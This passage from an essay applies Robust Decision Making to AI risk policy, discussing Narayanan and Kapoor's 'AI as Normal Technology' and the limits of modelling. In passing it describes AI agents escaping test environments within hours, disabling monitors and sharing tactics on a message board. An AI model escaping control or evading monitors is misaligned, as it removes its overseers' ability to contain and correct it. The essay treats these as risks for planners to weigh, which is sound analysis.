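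Stopping the test automatically prevents more escapes than hiring night staff, which a manager might have thought of first, but it also interrupts more harmless tests. Suppose these false alarms waste $2 million of work a year and an escape would cost $50 million. In the fast-escape futures, the automatic stop cuts the failures from 35 in 40 to 15 in 40. If those futures are equally likely, it saves an average of $25 million in them, so it breaks even if the chance of a fast escape is 8% a year, even without counting its benefits in the slower futures. The developer has to judge whether there is more than an 8% chance in a given year that its agents will try to escape and be able to do so within four hours. Staff who couldn't agree on an exact figure might still agree on whether it is above 8%, particularly after the break-in at Hugging Face.

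### Policies that people can support for different reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor look for robust policies without a computer model. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. They describe this as the median outcome but don't attach probabilities to it.

People who expect superintelligence soon are unlikely to accept this prediction, so Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that don't depend on settling the disagreement. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks and want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They oppose drastic measures justified by the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI, because such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

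Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), divides the proposals it covers into four kinds. Under the first three, governments should protect democratic institutions and civil society, build the technical and policy skills that good defences require, and take measures that would help however AI develops. The fourth consists of measures based on the assumption that AI will remain under human control.

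Proposals of the fourth kind depend on one side of the disagreement being right. Narayanan's talk slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, sum up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion", where diffusion means getting more people and organisations to use AI. If AI is a normal technology, diffusion spreads its benefits and gives people practice in dealing with its faults. In a future like Take-Off, however, it would give a system with hidden goals control over more services. An RDM analyst would test resilience and diffusion as separate policies, because they fail in different futures.

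Some evidence suggests that people who reject the approach's premise can still accept the rest of it. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, another LessWrong post, objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like past technologies. It still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason: countries can't safely let their defences fall behind because AI is not normal.

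Resilience is much less useful against irreversible harm. A hospital can restore its records after a cyberattack, but a developer can't recall stolen model weights and humanity can't recover from extinction. Suppose analysts simulate 1,000 accidents and find that a programme of backups and emergency teams halves the damage in 990 of them but does nothing in the other ten, the irreversible ones that many people fear most.

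Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters can reply that some resilience measures also prevent disasters. Fixing software flaws, for example, makes it harder for an AI agent to escape and easier to limit the damage if it does. They can add that drastic measures may do permanent harm too, since a government that took control of all advanced AI research might never give it up. Both replies are reasonable, but they support choosing preventive measures that do little harm if the threat is imaginary, rather than relying on society to recover.

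Adaptive plans have a similar weakness, because they work only if the warning comes early enough for somebody to act on it. The water agency could wait for a five-year average because its reserves would fall slowly, but in the illustration, agents could escape in two hours. The faster a threat develops, the more of the response a planner has to put in place beforehand.

### What a model can't test

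RDM needs a model good enough to connect a plan with its results. Hydrologists know roughly where water goes when it rains, but nobody has an equally good model of how an AI system acquires hidden goals or how rival governments would react if it did. RAND's *Enhancing Strategic Planning with Massive Scenario Generation* describes an experiment that began without a model, using only a careful list of conditions that might distinguish one situation from another, drawn from individual thinking and group brainstorming. A computer can combine such conditions into thousands of scenarios, but it can't work out whether a plan would fail in each one unless someone supplies a rule for deciding. For AI, it may be more practical to model small parts of the problem, such as whether an alert would come before an AI system escaped.

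Even a good model leaves out some ways a plan can fail, and running it more times will not reveal them. The Inland Empire team created future weather by rearranging local records and adding the trends from climate models. The day-to-day and month-to-month variation therefore matched the past, and none of the 200 futures could contain a new pattern of drought. The model of escaping agents cannot represent agents that disable the monitor, or that use a message board to share what they have learned, as OpenAI's did.

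Lempert expects such surprises. The recommended response in the 2025 paper on deep uncertainty is to use several different models, involve the people a decision affects, and keep learning as events unfold. Different models are likely to have different blind spots, and a hospital manager may know of a failure that no modeller would think of. These steps make surprises less common but can't eliminate them.

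The ranges also depend on judgements about what is plausible. If the developer in the illustration had believed that no agent could escape in under 16 hours, it would have tested only 40 futures and found four failures. The plan would have looked fairly safe, and the developer would have attributed the failures to slow staff instead of fast agents. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it underestimated what its prototype could do.

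In an early RDM study of climate policy, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes with subsidies for clean technology in 1,611 futures. They kept only futures in which their model reproduced the economic history of the previous 50 years and no technology spread faster than the fastest on record. These limits are sensible ways to exclude implausible futures from a study of power stations, but in a study of AI, the same limit on how fast technology spreads could exclude the futures that worry people most.

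Defenders of RDM can answer that planners should make the ranges wide, because testing a plan in an unlikely future takes only some computer time. Someone who thinks fast escapes are absurd can include them in the test and still argue in the fifth step that their probability is below 8%. The choice of futures may also matter less than it seems. In at least one case study, it greatly changed how robust each plan looked but had little effect on which plans ranked highest.

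That answer works when planners use the runs to find weaknesses, but less well when they choose a plan by counting the futures in which each one does well enough, a rule philosophers call robust satisficing. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines arguments for this rule, including some from voting theory. If we think of each future as a voter, the analysts decide who gets a vote. Suppose one plan fails in ten very dry futures out of 100, while another fails in 20 very wet ones, so the first plan wins. If the analysts add 20 more very dry futures in which only the first plan fails, it fails in 30 and the second plan wins, although nobody has learned anything new about the weather. Planners who count futures therefore need to explain why each future deserves equal weight, which is hard to do without discussing how likely the futures are.
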